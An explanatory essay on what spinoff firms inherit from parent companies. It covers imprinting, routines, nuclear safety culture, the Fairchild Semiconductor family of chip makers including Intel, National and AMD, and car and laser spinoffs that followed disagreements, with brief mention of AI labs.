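# What spinoff companies inherit from their parents, from Fairchild Semiconductor to AI labs

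## What a spinoff can inherit and how inheritance is shown

A spinoff is a new firm whose founders previously worked for an existing firm in the same industry. Researchers call the earlier employer the parent and the new firm its offspring, or progeny. The word has another meaning in finance, where it refers to a division that a company sells or hands to its shareholders. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) defines a spinoff as a new firm that competes in its parent's industry and has no equity tie to any established firm in that industry. Semiconductors, disk drives and lasers have all produced many spinoffs. Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker, had so many that they were nicknamed "Fairchildren".

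People who leave a firm to found a competitor know how its products work, and they have also seen how it runs a project, whom it promotes and which risks it worries about. Sociologists and management scholars have studied for decades how much of this founders carry into the new company, mostly in industries far from artificial intelligence. The question now applies to AI too, since former employees of OpenAI founded its competitor Anthropic. There, the habits that founders might carry over include how a company handles a technology it considers dangerous.

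To see what a parent contributes, researchers need to compare spinoffs with de novo firms, which are new firms whose founders came from outside the population of firms under study. *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005) counted a Silicon Valley law firm as de novo if it had no parent in Silicon Valley. A firm founded there by a lawyer from a New York firm would have counted as de novo, even though the founder brought habits from New York. De novo firms are a useful comparison, but their founders are rarely free of influence from earlier employers.

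Much of this research grew out of organizational ecology, the study of how populations of organizations are founded, change and die. Organizational ecologists assume that organizations change slowly compared with the world around them, so an industry renews itself mainly because some firms fail and others replace them. If so, what a firm has at its founding matters a great deal. But the ecologists focused on populations, and Howard (2012) points out in *Organizational Genealogy* that they paid little attention to how one firm passes its characteristics to another. Researchers began tracing parent firms and their offspring to fill that gap.

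### Where the idea of inheritance came from

The usual starting point is a 1965 handbook chapter by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. *Social Structure & Organizations*, from the podcast series Talking About Organizations, highlights two of its ideas. One is the "liability of newness", the tendency of new kinds of organization to fail because their members have yet to work out and share new ways of working. The other is imprinting, the lasting effect of the conditions in which an organization was formed. Stinchcombe's example, in an essay republished as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, is the building trade. Its specialized craftsmen, subcontractors and contracts with the customer took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. Stinchcombe argues that this arrangement lasted partly because it suits the work and partly because of tradition and vested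 interests.

In that example, the imprint comes from a period and a place, not a parent firm. Two unrelated builders who set up in the same decade would have the same imprint. Later writers used "imprinting" for the influence of parents rather than eras, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

A spinoff may inherit its parent's routines, the repeated ways of doing a task that an organization keeps even when individuals change. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as an organization's memory in their 1982 book on economic change. People have limited time and attention, so they fall back on how the firm did things last time, including how it settled quarrels. The management theorist Bill McKelvey argued the same year, in Howard's summary, that a firm's working knowledge is spread across its members and that no single person could hold all of it. A founding team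 therefore leaves with only part of that knowledge, and which part depends on who is on the team.

Jack Brittain and John Freeman applied these ideas to the chip industry in papers from 1980 and 1986 on why people leave a firm to start another. Ganco (2013) cites their work for the finding that more technologically advanced firms produce more founders. Agarwal and colleagues later found a more complicated pattern among disk drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Firms that were strong in technology or good at getting to market early produced more spinoffs, but firms with both strengths produced fewer. The proposed explanation is that employees leave when they see good ideas going unused.

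None of this yet showed that offspring resemble their parents. According to Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Brittain, Freeman and other scholars of the 1980s posited that part of a parent's "blueprint" would travel with the founders, and few tried to measure the consequences. (Blueprint has since acquired a narrower sense, a founder's idea of how the firm should hire, motivate and direct people.)

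In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research on imprinting. They define it as a process in which an organization or person takes on features of its surroundings during a short period of unusual openness to influence, then keeps those features after the surroundings change. Because the definition covers people as well as firms, it suggests a plausible mechanism for inheritance, in which an employer shapes an employee early in a career and the employee later shapes a new firm. It also sets a demanding standard, since a similarity that is visible at founding but gone three years later does not count as an imprint.

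### What founders carry

Founders may take four kinds of thing with them, and these behave differently.

Technical skill is the most obvious inheritance. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and could not write it all down, so a parent has trouble stopping employees from taking it with them. Inherited skill can also include non-scientific knowledge. Howard reviews a study of medical device start-ups in which founders also benefited from having learned how to get a product through regulation.

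Resources include clients, money, contacts and a good name. Investors and customers consider where a founder used to work when deciding how much to risk on the new firm, and senior people often bring junior colleagues with them. Colleagues who stay can still use a technique that a departing engineer takes to a spinoff, but the parent loses some resources when the spinoff gains them, such as a client who follows a departing lawyer. Phillips therefore treats a founding as a hazard to the parent.

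A spinoff can also inherit routines. A new firm needs ways to set pay, divide work, resolve disputes and decide when to make exceptions, and its founders can use the parent's system as a template. They may copy it without much thought because their first concern is keeping the firm in business.

Beliefs are hard to separate from routines. In the 2005 study of law firms, Phillips distinguished two ways a parent's treatment of women could reappear in its offspring. Founders might reproduce the parent's rules on working hours, leave and promotion without any view about how those rules affect women's careers. Or they might have come to see women as natural leaders, or as natural subordinates, from years of working alongside them. Either route could produce the same list of partners, so a researcher can't infer the founders' beliefs from that list.

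### Safety culture: what a firm writes, does and believes

The idea of safety culture, which came from the nuclear industry, presents the same difficulty. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident without defining it precisely. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Outside the nuclear industry, it can be defined more loosely as the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals.

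The group expected almost any plant manager to say of such a culture, "But this is what we do already", and it attached a long list of questions an organization could use to examine itself. It reasoned that attitudes are intangible but leave visible signs, and that one has to use those signs to test the underlying attitudes. It considered good procedures necessary but insufficient if staff followed them mechanically.

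Chernobyl itself shows why. In 1992, after more information had come out of the Soviet Union, the IAEA group revised its account of the accident and moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the regulators. Some supposed violations had been permitted. For example, the chief engineer had given special approval, in accordance with regulations, for the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system for a test. The group now thought that switching it off had played no part in the accident, but still saw a sign of poor safety culture in the staff leaving it off for far longer than the test required while the reactor ran at half power.

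Some conduct was careless even though it satisfied the rules, but there were also careful rules that nobody enforced. Soviet regulations required the designers of a nuclear plant to list every departure from the safety rules and have it authorized. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA published as an annex, found that the reactor departed from the rules and that the design documents contained no such list.

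It therefore helps to separate what a firm writes, what it does and what its people believe. Before Chernobyl, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan had already drawn a sharp distinction between an organization's formal structure and its day-to-day work. To find out what people believe, the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein recommended looking for places where conduct differs from stated values, and then asking what drives the conduct. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, applies this advice to power plants. An AI lab's frontier safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards, belongs to the first category. Similar frameworks show that two labs have made similar promises, but other evidence is needed to show that the labs behave alike or that their staff think alike.

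### Four explanations of one resemblance

Suppose a company called Alder makes infusion pumps for hospitals. In 2015 three of its engineers leave to found Birch, which also makes pumps. By 2020 both companies have an unusual rule that any engineer may stop a shipment and nobody in sales can overrule the decision. Where did Birch get the rule?

The first explanation that comes to mind is inheritance, meaning that the founders learned the rule at Alder and took it with them. If so, Alder must have had the rule before they left, and we would expect Birch to have had it early, before many outsiders arrived.

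But the founders may have held the same view before they worked at Alder, and may have applied there because Alder was known to be careful. This is selection, the hardest rival explanation to exclude. Birch would look the same in 2020 either way. Comparing it with de novo pump makers does not help much, since founders with strong opinions about safety would differ from other founders whether or not they had worked at Alder. Evidence from before the job does help, such as a student thesis or a complaint that one of them made to an earlier employer. Hiring dates can help as well. An engineer who joined Alder in 2008, when it let the sales department ship what it liked, did not join because of the rule. In the law firm models, Phillips addressed part of this problem by controlling for whether the parent already had women partners when the founder joined.

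A third possibility is a shared environment. Perhaps a faulty pump killed several patients in 2014, and every hospital began to ask its suppliers who could stop a shipment. If de novo pump makers, founded in 2015 by complete outsiders, have the rule as often as Alder's offspring do, Alder probably contributed little. Real genealogies suggest that the effects of era and lineage can be separated in this way. *Imprinting through inheritance*, a study of several family trees of firms, found that conditions in the founding era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation was but did not influence later generations, each of which resembled the one before it.

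Or Birch may have managed without the rule until 2019, then adopted it on the advice of a quality manager hired from a third company. That is diffusion, the spread of a practice between existing organizations through copying, hiring, shared advisers or rules, rather than through the founding of a new one. The best evidence here is when the practice first appeared at each company. If Birch had the rule in 2016 and Alder only in 2018, the parent may have learned it from the spinoff.

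However, a rule that a spinoff adopts late may still reflect something inherited from its parent. A company of five people doesn't need a formal right to stop shipments, because they can simply talk to each other. Birch's founders could have brought a conviction with them from Alder and made it a written rule only when Birch had two hundred employees. The explanations can also be true together. Cautious people may choose a cautious employer, become more cautious there, and then found a company just as the regulator begins to demand caution of everyone.

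Published studies seldom have all the evidence that this example assumes. Agarwal and colleagues criticized earlier authors, including Phillips, for assuming inheritance without testing for it. They tested whether a disk drive spinoff's know-how tracked its parent's at the time of founding, and found that it did. Selection may still explain part of this result, because able engineers may seek out able firms. Phillips acknowledged that the 2005 study of law firms did not identify the transfer of any specific routine. Such work establishes a pattern across many firms that inheritance would explain well. A claim about a single pair of companies has no such pattern to support it, so it depends on documents and dates.

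### Where the family metaphor fails

The genealogy metaphor is imperfect because founders, unlike children, can choose some of what they inherit, as Howard observes. They can decide which of the old firm's practices to repeat, and they can also decide to do the opposite. If founders ban a practice because they saw it go wrong at their last employer, the parent has strongly influenced the new company even though the two differ on that practice, so looking only for similarities would miss the influence.

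A firm may also have more than two parents, or one parent that supplied a single founder out of six. Phillips reasoned that having several parents should help a firm if resources matter most, since each founder adds contacts, but should hurt it if routines matter most, since the founders have to negotiate between different ideas of how to run the firm. Having several parents also makes it harder to tell which one a given habit came from.

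Firms also keep learning after they are founded, from competitors, regulators, new staff and their own accidents. The parent changes too, so Birch should be compared with Alder as it was in 2015, when the three engineers left, not as it was in 2020. Evidence of what Alder was like in 2015 may survive only in old documents and in the memories of people who have since taken sides.

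## Fairchild Semiconductor and the firms its employees founded

The best-known family of spinoffs began at a laboratory that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, opened in Mountain View, California, in 1956 to develop silicon devices. Shockley was excellent at judging scientific talent but managed it poorly. In 1957 eight of his employees left together to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and his own firm later failed. Over the next three decades, people who left Fairchild founded about two dozen more chip makers, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

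### The split from Shockley

The eight objected to how Shockley treated people and to what he wanted them to build. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, describes how Shockley barred Jean Hoerni, a gifted experimentalist, from the laboratory for a time and had him calculate curves in a rented apartment. Shockley also believed in firing people publicly. He would gather the group and tell one man, without warning, to clear out his desk.

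The technical quarrel was about silicon transistors, which the staff had expected to make. Shockley turned instead to a four-layer diode around the time he won the Nobel Prize in 1956. He had invented the device himself, but it was hard to manufacture and had few likely customers. Gordon Moore recalled that he and Robert Noyce wrote to Shockley about both problems. Harry Sello, who followed them to Fairchild six months after they left, told Berlin that the staff could have built the silicon transistor "as easy as falling off a log" if Shockley had let them.

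Moore told the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007) that before the dissidents thought of founding a firm, they appealed directly to Shockley's backer, Arnold Beckman. They suggested that Shockley become a professor and consultant while somebody else ran the company. Beckman decided to stick with Shockley, and the dissidents felt they could not stay. Seven of them, not yet including Noyce, looked for an employer that would hire them as a group, until a young New York banker named Arthur Rock persuaded them to start their own firm. Moore said one attraction was that nobody would have to sell his house. In September 1957 they signed a contract with Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a military contractor on Long Island. Fairchild Camera financed the new firm in return for an option to buy it, and exercised the option in 1959.

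Fairchild's founders brought their knowledge of silicon from Shockley's laboratory, where, according to the historian Christophe Lécuyer, whose research Berlin cites, they had already built experimental silicon transistors. Moore credited Shockley with the choice of silicon, which was unusual at the time. Even Bell Labs still made almost all its transistors from germanium, which was easier to work with. The founders had plainly learned the technique from their parent firm, since most of the industry was not using it. The same training did not guarantee success, though. As a reminder that "corporate genealogy is not destiny", Berlin mentions the company that Dean Knapic, another Shockley employee, founded a few months later.

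Shockley's influence on Fairchild's management is harder to identify. Noyce, who became general manager in 1959, was nearly his opposite. The heads of marketing and manufacturing argued so fiercely that a senior executive thought they would come to blows, but Noyce usually sat back and let them finish. He may have learned from Shockley what to avoid, but his temperament would explain his conduct equally well. Charles Sporck, who ran manufacturing under him, recalled in *National Semiconductor Oral History* (2015) that Noyce was, if anything, too nice and had trouble saying no.

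### Counting Fairchild's offspring

The number of spinoffs credited to Fairchild depends on the rule for choosing each firm's parent. The economist Steven Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, used a strict rule. He started with the 101 "merchant" producers (firms that made chips to sell rather than for their own use) that had entered the industry by 1986 and were large enough to appear on a consulting firm's sales lists. He traced the origins of 92 of these, and added smaller Silicon Valley firms from a genealogy compiled by the trade association Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI).

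The result was 91 spinoffs from 27 parents. Fairchild had 24, National Semiconductor nine, Intel six and Signetics five, and the last three were spinoffs of Fairchild. Parents in Silicon Valley accounted for 79 of the 91. That share is partly due to the sources, because the SEMI genealogy included small and short-lived Silicon Valley firms, while a spinoff elsewhere was counted only if it was big enough to appear on the sales lists.

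Klepper gave each spinoff a single parent, the last employer of the founder whose name came first in the genealogy. This keeps the counting simple but leaves out the founder's earlier employers. Hoerni, for example, left Shockley for Fairchild, left Fairchild to help found Amelco, and later founded Intersil. Klepper lists Union Carbide, Hoerni's last employer, as Intersil's parent, so neither Intersil nor its four spinoffs descend from Fairchild in his tree. Under the same rule, VLSI Technology's parent is Synertek, although its first-listed founder had also worked at Fairchild and another founder came from Xerox.

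Klepper also had to decide whether to count National as a Fairchild spinoff. Engineers from Sperry Rand had founded it in Connecticut in 1959, and by 1967 it was in serious trouble. Its investors hired Sporck, who brought a team from Fairchild and rebuilt the company in California. Klepper followed general practice and treated the rebuilt National as a new firm with Fairchild as its parent. If he had gone by the original founding, he would not have counted National, one of Fairchild's most successful spinoffs, or National's own nine spinoffs as Fairchild's descendants. His choice makes sense for a study of inheritance, because the people who decided how the new National would work had come from Fairchild.

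*The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper 2009), a later comparison of the chip and car industries, lets car makers have secondary parents, which are other car firms where the main founder had worked earlier or where a less important founder had worked. A similar rule for chip makers could put some of Hoerni's earlier employers back into Intersil's ancestry.

Looser criteria for counting Fairchild's descendants give much larger totals. The Computer History Museum reports that a 1986 edition of the SEMI chart traced 126 chip companies to Fairchild. It also cites a 2014 count by Endeavor Insight that connected 92 public companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, worth about $2.1 trillion, to Fairchild's founders and employees. The museum's online list, *Fairchildren*, includes Apple, whose founders came from Atari and Hewlett-Packard. Apple's link to Fairchild is Mike Markkula, a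 Fairchild and Intel veteran who served as Apple's chairman and helped raise its money. The list also includes Google, whose founders came from Stanford but whose investors included venture capital firms started by Fairchild alumni.

An investor's former employer is a weak guide to how a company works, though such links are real and may have mattered a good deal to the companies. Google's founders had never worked at Fairchild, so they could not have brought its habits with them. The larger family trees therefore show the spread of money and advice as much as inheritance.

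### Successful parents had successful offspring

Klepper then asked whether better firms produced more and better spinoffs. He divided producers by whether they had ranked among the 20 largest merchant producers in at least one year.

| | Top-20 producers | Other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined years of production | 695 | 510 |
| Spinoffs | 73 | 18 |
| Spinoffs per firm per year | 0.105 | 0.035 |
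| Spinoffs that reached the top 20 | 19 (26%) | 2 (11%) |

A leading producer was about three times as likely as another firm to spawn a spinoff in a given year, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Fairchild contributed a lot to this difference, but the pattern also appeared outside Silicon Valley, where leading firms had 12 recorded spinoffs and the others had none. Size is another possible explanation, since the leading firms were on average well over ten times larger and produced fewer spinoffs relative to their size. Klepper was wary of adjusting for size, because founders tended to be senior people and a firm with ten times the staff does not have ten times as many senior managers.

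The evidence on quality is weaker. Spinoffs of leading firms reached the top 20 more than twice as often as other spinoffs, but with only 18 firms in the comparison group, the difference was not statistically significant. Klepper also noted that the two successful spinoffs from lesser firms both had founders who had worked for a top-20 producer, and he concluded that such experience was virtually necessary for reaching the top. He may be right, but he did not report how many founders of the 16 less successful firms had the same experience. If most of them did, it would do little to explain which firms succeeded.

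Klepper measured sales rankings and founding dates, not how firms paid people or made decisions. His figures therefore can't show that spinoffs inherited their parents' culture, even if successful parents did tend to have successful spinoffs. He suggested that leading firms may have had abler employees to begin with, which would be selection, or that working for them taught people how to organize and compete, which would be inheritance, but mainly of competence.

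A spinoff can also succeed by abandoning whatever held its parent back. By 1985 Fairchild's share of the market had fallen to 5 percent, while Intel and National each had 10 percent and AMD had 7. Only a comparison of particular practices can show whether these three firms worked as Fairchild had.

### Intel: research moves into the factory

Sporck, by then general manager, left Fairchild for National in early 1967 with several production and marketing managers. Noyce founded Intel in 1968 with Moore, who had been Fairchild's head of research. Jerry Sanders, the director of marketing, founded AMD in 1969 with seven other former Fairchild employees.

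Much of the evidence about what Fairchild's employees did next comes from their own recollections decades later, which need checking. Sporck remembered that Noyce had already decided to start Intel when Sporck resigned. Moore dated the decision to when Fairchild was passing Noyce over for chief executive, a post that became vacant only in October 1967, after Sporck had left. Moore also said that Noyce had raised the idea with him once before, so Sporck may have been right that Noyce was restless but mistaken about how far the plan had gone.

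The best-documented practice is the separation of research from manufacturing. Fairchild's founders had developed their first transistors on the factory's own production lines. The company later moved research to a laboratory in Palo Alto, away from the factory in Mountain View, and new products began to stall between the laboratory and the factory. Chip making depended on conditions that engineers did not yet understand, and Berlin notes that contamination caused many of the problems. In August 1961 Moore and a colleague reported to Noyce that trimming the oxide on a device now helped, although it had not helped a year earlier. In another case, engineers increasing production of a transistor lost nearly two weeks' work because one step had run too hot. Relations between the sites were also poor, and Palo Alto staff accused people from Mountain View of taking their paper and pencils.

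This hurt Fairchild most in metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) technology, where it led the research but could not turn it into products. Early MOS devices were slow and unstable, but the technology eventually let designers put far more transistors on a chip. Fairchild once told the trade press that an MOS transistor would soon be on sale, then announced three weeks later that the device was still in the laboratory, with no known release date. Meanwhile, General Microelectronics, a spinoff co-founded by former Fairchild employees, released the first commercial MOS integrated circuit in 1964.

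Intel's founders had seen the problem from both sides, since Moore had run Fairchild's laboratory and Noyce had received its reports. At Intel they did development work in the factory. At the Computer History Museum panel, Wilfred Corrigan, who joined Fairchild in 1968 and later ran it, reminded Moore of a remark Moore had made in those days, that Intel had shown "you really can transfer products from Palo Alto to Mountain View". Moore was joking that the kind of work done in Fairchild's Palo Alto laboratory had finally reached production in Mountain View, but in Intel's factory instead of Fairchild's.

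Klepper, drawing on the historian Ross Bassett, lists Moore's frustration over MOS among the reasons for founding Intel. But when Sanders offered that explanation at the panel, Moore answered "Not quite". He said he had thought he had the best job in the industry, and left because Noyce was leaving and outsiders were coming in to run the company.

But his answer is about why he left, and people who leave a firm for one reason may still remember its other failures when they design the next one. *Learning the Silicon Valley Way* (Moore and Davis 2012), a chapter first published in 2004, uses the history of Shockley, Fairchild and Intel to describe how scientists and engineers learned to organize a business around new technology. Intel's factory-based development fits that description, since it reversed Fairchild's practice and would be hard to explain without reference to it.

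National also developed products in the factory, but it may have been continuing a change that Fairchild had begun. Sporck said that Fairchild had gradually moved most development back to the production lines before he left, except where a change was "really exotic". MOS was presumably one of the exceptions. If so, the production managers who went to National had already seen the remedy in use, while Moore's laboratory still had the problem.

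According to the Computer History Museum, AMD's founding strategy was to build improved versions of popular circuits from Fairchild and Texas Instruments. It therefore had little original research to hand over to a factory, so it had less need of a remedy for problems with that handover.

### Stock options and hierarchy

Fairchild was slow to offer stock options widely, although the Computer History Museum credits it with granting them early and so encouraging people to take risks. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Fairchild's parent company granted options on just 5,300 shares in 1965, when it had 11,545 employees. The grants rose to 73,400 shares in 1966 and 215,525 in 1967, but by the end of 1967 Sporck and his team had left for National. Klepper, citing Sporck's memoir and Lécuyer, names the meager options for leading managers as one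 of the reasons for the move.

National gave options to all its employees. Asked about this policy in 2014, Sporck said it had started at Fairchild. Fairchild certainly gave options to some people, but the 1965 figures make it hard to believe that it gave them to everyone. National therefore kept Fairchild's practice of granting options but extended it to all employees. Intel made a similar change. Chip History's *Intel’s Founding Strategy* attributes it to Moore's belief that employees who owned part of the company would care more about its success and would come to see private offices as a waste of their own money.

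Both firms could have decided to offer stock options without any connection to Fairchild. In 1960 a manager at an electronics company complained to *Business Week* that "you can't get anyone today" without options. Engineers and scientists across the industry were coming to expect them by then, so competition for staff would have pushed any new chip maker to offer them. Klepper attributes the departure of AMD's founders to conflict after Fairchild hired a chief executive from outside, and he does not mention options.

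Another reason Sporck made employees owners was to keep unions out. He traced his dislike of unions to General Electric, where he had worked for almost nine years before Fairchild hired him. Fairchild's managers opposed unions too, but Sporck traced Noyce's dislike of them to an earlier job at Philco. Fairchild had brought together people who already agreed about unions, and National's policy might have been the same if Sporck had left General Electric to found it directly.

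Hierarchy is more complicated because Fairchild's employees dealt with two organizations. Intel kept the informal manners of Fairchild's California division, not those of its more formal parent company in the East. Sporck had known practically nobody at General Electric except his immediate boss, but at Fairchild in California anyone could walk into the general manager's office, and founders with doctorates worked on the factory floor. Moore and Noyce disliked the parent company's big offices and reserved parking, according to Chip History, and gave Intel cubicles instead. They also divided power equally between themselves, regardless of their titles.

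National's managers had the same informal background, and Sporck described openness as typical of California companies. But he also called the rebuilding of National "brutal", because money was short and changes had to happen fast. AMD seems to have depended more on one person. The Silicon Valley Engineering Council's *Mr. W. J. “Jerry” Sanders 2008* describes the company's brash, colorful personality as Sanders's own. If that is accurate, much of AMD's style came from its founder and not necessarily from Fairchild.

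### Controlling costs

National's approach to manufacturing costs is the clearest case of a practice that founders carried over from Fairchild. In the early 1960s Noyce, who had an interest in a small radio factory in Hong Kong and knew how low wages were there, proposed sending transistors to the city for assembly. Sporck and Julius Blank, one of the eight founders, went there to set up a plant, which opened in 1963. Corrigan, who was then at Motorola in Phoenix, remembered that Motorola put its effort into automation instead. He did not go to Asia to consider assembly until about 1966.

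When Corrigan moved to Fairchild in 1968, he was surprised to find that its hand-assembled transistors cost about the same as Motorola's automated ones. He also found that the Hong Kong plant kept far better records than the factory in Mountain View, California, where he could not get any reliable figures. The manager in Hong Kong could tell him what a transistor had cost on the previous night's third shift.

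Sporck took the idea of overseas assembly to National. He considered Hong Kong but thought Fairchild too dominant there, so he chose Singapore and then added Penang in Malaysia. He ended up with around four overseas factories, partly so that trouble in one country would not stop production. He called in Fred Bialek, who had managed overseas operations for Fairchild's microcircuits, to start the Singapore plant.

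The evidence here meets most of the tests for inheritance. Fairchild had the practice before the founders left, some of the same people ran it at both companies, and at least one major rival had been doing something else. Sporck and his colleagues also extended the practice by spreading assembly across several countries, and they used the lower costs to move from military customers into much larger commercial markets.

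The transfer hurt Fairchild. Sanders recalled that Sporck took nearly all the key manufacturing managers with him, and that National became a "manufacturing powerhouse" while Fairchild struggled to make what it sold. Fairchild also did not have its costs under control, yet its head office was reluctant to pay for test equipment. Sanders said the company did not test every device it shipped to RCA, a large customer, expecting RCA to return any that did not work.

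Intel also used cheap hand assembly. Moore remembered comparing an Intel line, where Chinese workers applied epoxy by hand, with a fully automated line that IBM was showing off, and concluding that Intel's was cheaper and probably faster. The case that Intel inherited this practice is weaker than the case for National because, as Klepper notes, the leading Silicon Valley firms all came to assemble components abroad. Intel's founders knew the practice from Fairchild, but by the time Intel had products to assemble, they could also have learned it from competitors.

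### Marketing and the choice of products

At its best, Fairchild set a price low enough to open a market and then worked out how to make the product for less than that. Sanders learned that television makers would buy millions of one transistor if it cost no more than $1.05, when Fairchild was selling it to the military for about $150. He and Tom Bay, the head of marketing, took the problem to Noyce at home, and Noyce immediately agreed to the lower price. When customers doubted integrated circuits, Noyce offered the circuits for less than the separate components would cost. According to Moore, this was also well below what Fairchild spent to make them.

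National kept this approach. Sporck and Bay had worked closely together at Fairchild, where Bay found the business and Sporck committed the factory to a cost that would make the price possible. Under Sporck, National followed the same reasoning when it left the expensive but limited military market. As one might expect in a company run by someone from manufacturing, its marketing was in this respect an extension of its cost control.

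Intel set out to replace magnetic cores, then the standard form of computer memory, with semiconductor chips made by an MOS process. Klepper credits it with opening a market that many other firms then entered. The technology drew on Fairchild's research, but Fairchild had no established business in such chips for Intel to copy.

AMD's choice is the strangest of the three, because its founder, Sanders, had run marketing at Fairchild and then did something different. He launched a new Fairchild product every week throughout 1968, though Corrigan recalled that the factory could not make many of them. Lester Hogan, hired from Motorola to run Fairchild, then moved the company away from its own designs and toward second-sourcing, which means making interchangeable versions of another firm's chips so that customers do not depend on one supplier. Fairchild would copy a popular series from Texas Instruments.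 Sanders found the policy revolting and said so, and he believed this was why he lost his job.

Yet AMD started by improving on other companies' circuits, including those of Texas Instruments. This was closer to the policy Sanders had attacked than to the one he had led. When people suggested that AMD second-source a technology Fairchild had developed for a single customer, he refused because the market was too narrow, not because he objected to second-sourcing. Lack of money is a plausible reason for the change, since AMD began with about $100,000 and a firm that small would have struggled to persuade customers to adopt its own designs. So Sanders probably brought his knowledge of the market from Fairchild to AMD, but he did not bring the strategy.

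### Was there one Fairchild culture?

In the popular history, Fairchild's descendants share a culture. The Computer History Museum describes Intel as building on a Fairchild approach that put merit and openness ahead of hierarchy, and links this approach to the flat organizations of Silicon Valley today. The account is partly right, since the founders of Intel and National had both worked in an informal company and said they liked it. But the museum also traces the approach back to Hewlett-Packard and its "management by walking around", and Fairchild's founders came from Shockley, not Hewlett-Packard. If they adopted the style from a neighboring company, then the best-known part of the culture was not inherited from a parent firm, and companies unrelated to Fairchild could have adopted it too.

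Fairchild also probably had no single culture to pass on. Its laboratory and factory staff distrusted each other, its California managers resented the head office in the East, and its Hong Kong plant worked to standards that Mountain View did not meet. When the museum's David Laws introduced the 2007 panel, he quoted the writer Michael Malone, who thought that Fairchild's culture, if it had one, was "volatility incarnate".

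The differences among the three companies make more sense if each founding team drew on the part of Fairchild it had worked in. The people who rebuilt National came largely from production and took the manufacturing system. Intel's founders came from research and general management and set out to fix the fault that had kept their best technology from reaching customers. AMD's leader came from marketing and chose products that customers already wanted. This pattern fits McKelvey's view of how a firm's knowledge is divided among its members. Three firms are too few to establish a rule, but we would not expect them to differ so much if they had all inherited a single culture.

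Intel's founders had seen so many colleagues leave Fairchild that they were determined to prevent the same thing at Intel. Klepper, citing Tim Jackson's history of Intel, reports that they decided to threaten departing employees with trade-secret lawsuits, whether or not any secrets were involved. Intel still had six spinoffs by 1986.

The three firms' leaders also left Fairchild at different times. Sporck left while Noyce still ran the company. AMD's founders left after Hogan had brought in his own managers, and about sixty former Motorola employees followed him to Fairchild within two years. Sven Simonsen, one of AMD's founders, told the Computer History Museum (2013) that the new management let Sanders and John Carey go while the other six still worked there. Although AMD and National both descend from Fairchild, much of what AMD's founders were getting away from had come from Motorola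 only the year before.

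## Car, chip and laser firms founded after disagreements

AMD's founders were not unusual in leaving after a change of management. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the founding stories of leading spinoffs in the car, chip and laser industries. In many cases, the parent had rejected an idea that some of its senior people believed in, or had recently come under a new owner or chief executive. The founders' main motive seems to have been to try ideas that their employer would not, though money surely influenced them too.

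Economists already had three other explanations for spinoffs. Employees might hide a discovery because they fear the employer won't pay them properly for it. The employer might know about the idea but have less to gain from it than a new firm, for instance because the new product would take sales from an old one. Or employees might learn the business from a successful employer and then compete with it.

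Thompson and Klepper (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, argued that none of these explanations fitted the leading spinoffs. The employers often knew precisely what the founders wanted to do. If they had refused in order to protect existing sales, most employees would have understood why and been less frustrated. Founders who had only learned their trade from the parent should have done much the same things as the parent, but they commonly pursued what it had rejected.

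Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee (2018), in *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship*, also conclude that employees often tell their employers about their ideas and leave when the firm is uninterested. But they rely on Klepper's work for the claim about leaving, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Olds Motor Works and Spectra-Physics

Ransom Olds ran a successful engine company before he made cars. To pay for the move, he gave up control to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience. Olds Motor Works then produced the industry's first great car, the one-cylinder Curved Dash Runabout. But Olds clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to make larger cars and whether to improve production to reduce defects. The dispute forced him out in 1904, when the company was at its peak, and he founded Reo with money from some of his earlier backers.

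Roy Chapin, the head of sales, and Howard Coffin, the chief engineer, stayed two years longer. They proposed a four-cylinder car as a compromise between the Runabout and the larger cars that the Smiths preferred. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, so the two men left and founded E. R. Thomas-Detroit with backing from E. R. Thomas, who made expensive cars. To reduce Thomas's control, they persuaded Hugh Chalmers, a marketing executive, to buy half of Thomas's stock. Coffin then designed a cheap four-cylinder car to compete with Ford's Model T. Chalmers was not used to such large changes in his product and let a separate company develop the car. Chapin and Coffin formed that company, Hudson, in 1909 with two more Olds employees and money from a relative who owned a department store.

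Olds Motor Works had seven spinoffs, six of them after Ransom Olds's clash with the Smiths. By the time General Motors bought the company in 1908, it was no longer a leading car maker.

Eight of the nine leading car spinoffs that Klepper and Thompson list began with a dispute. The exception was Hupp, founded by an assistant superintendent from Ford. Some of the disputes were not about cars. The engineer Alanson Brush left Cadillac after a clash over the use of his patents. The Dodge brothers, who had largely produced Ford's cars, left partly because Henry Ford was slow to respond to their offer to sell him their stake.

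In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) used the same pattern to explain why the car industry gathered around Detroit, where four successful early firms had many successful spinoffs nearby. Pillai later re-examined this explanation in *Scaling Production* and pointed out that it relies mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is also a poor measure of inheritance, because a firm can last for decades with or without its parent's habits.

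Spectra-Physics made helium-neon lasers for scanners and studied several ways to improve them. It decided against one of these, making the laser much smaller. A research manager who had worked on the project thought the idea had more promise, and left to found Uniphase with an engineer and a marketing manager from another firm. Their work led to hand-held scanners, which made Uniphase successful. The founders took Spectra-Physics's technology and research results with them, but disagreed with the company about what to do with those results.

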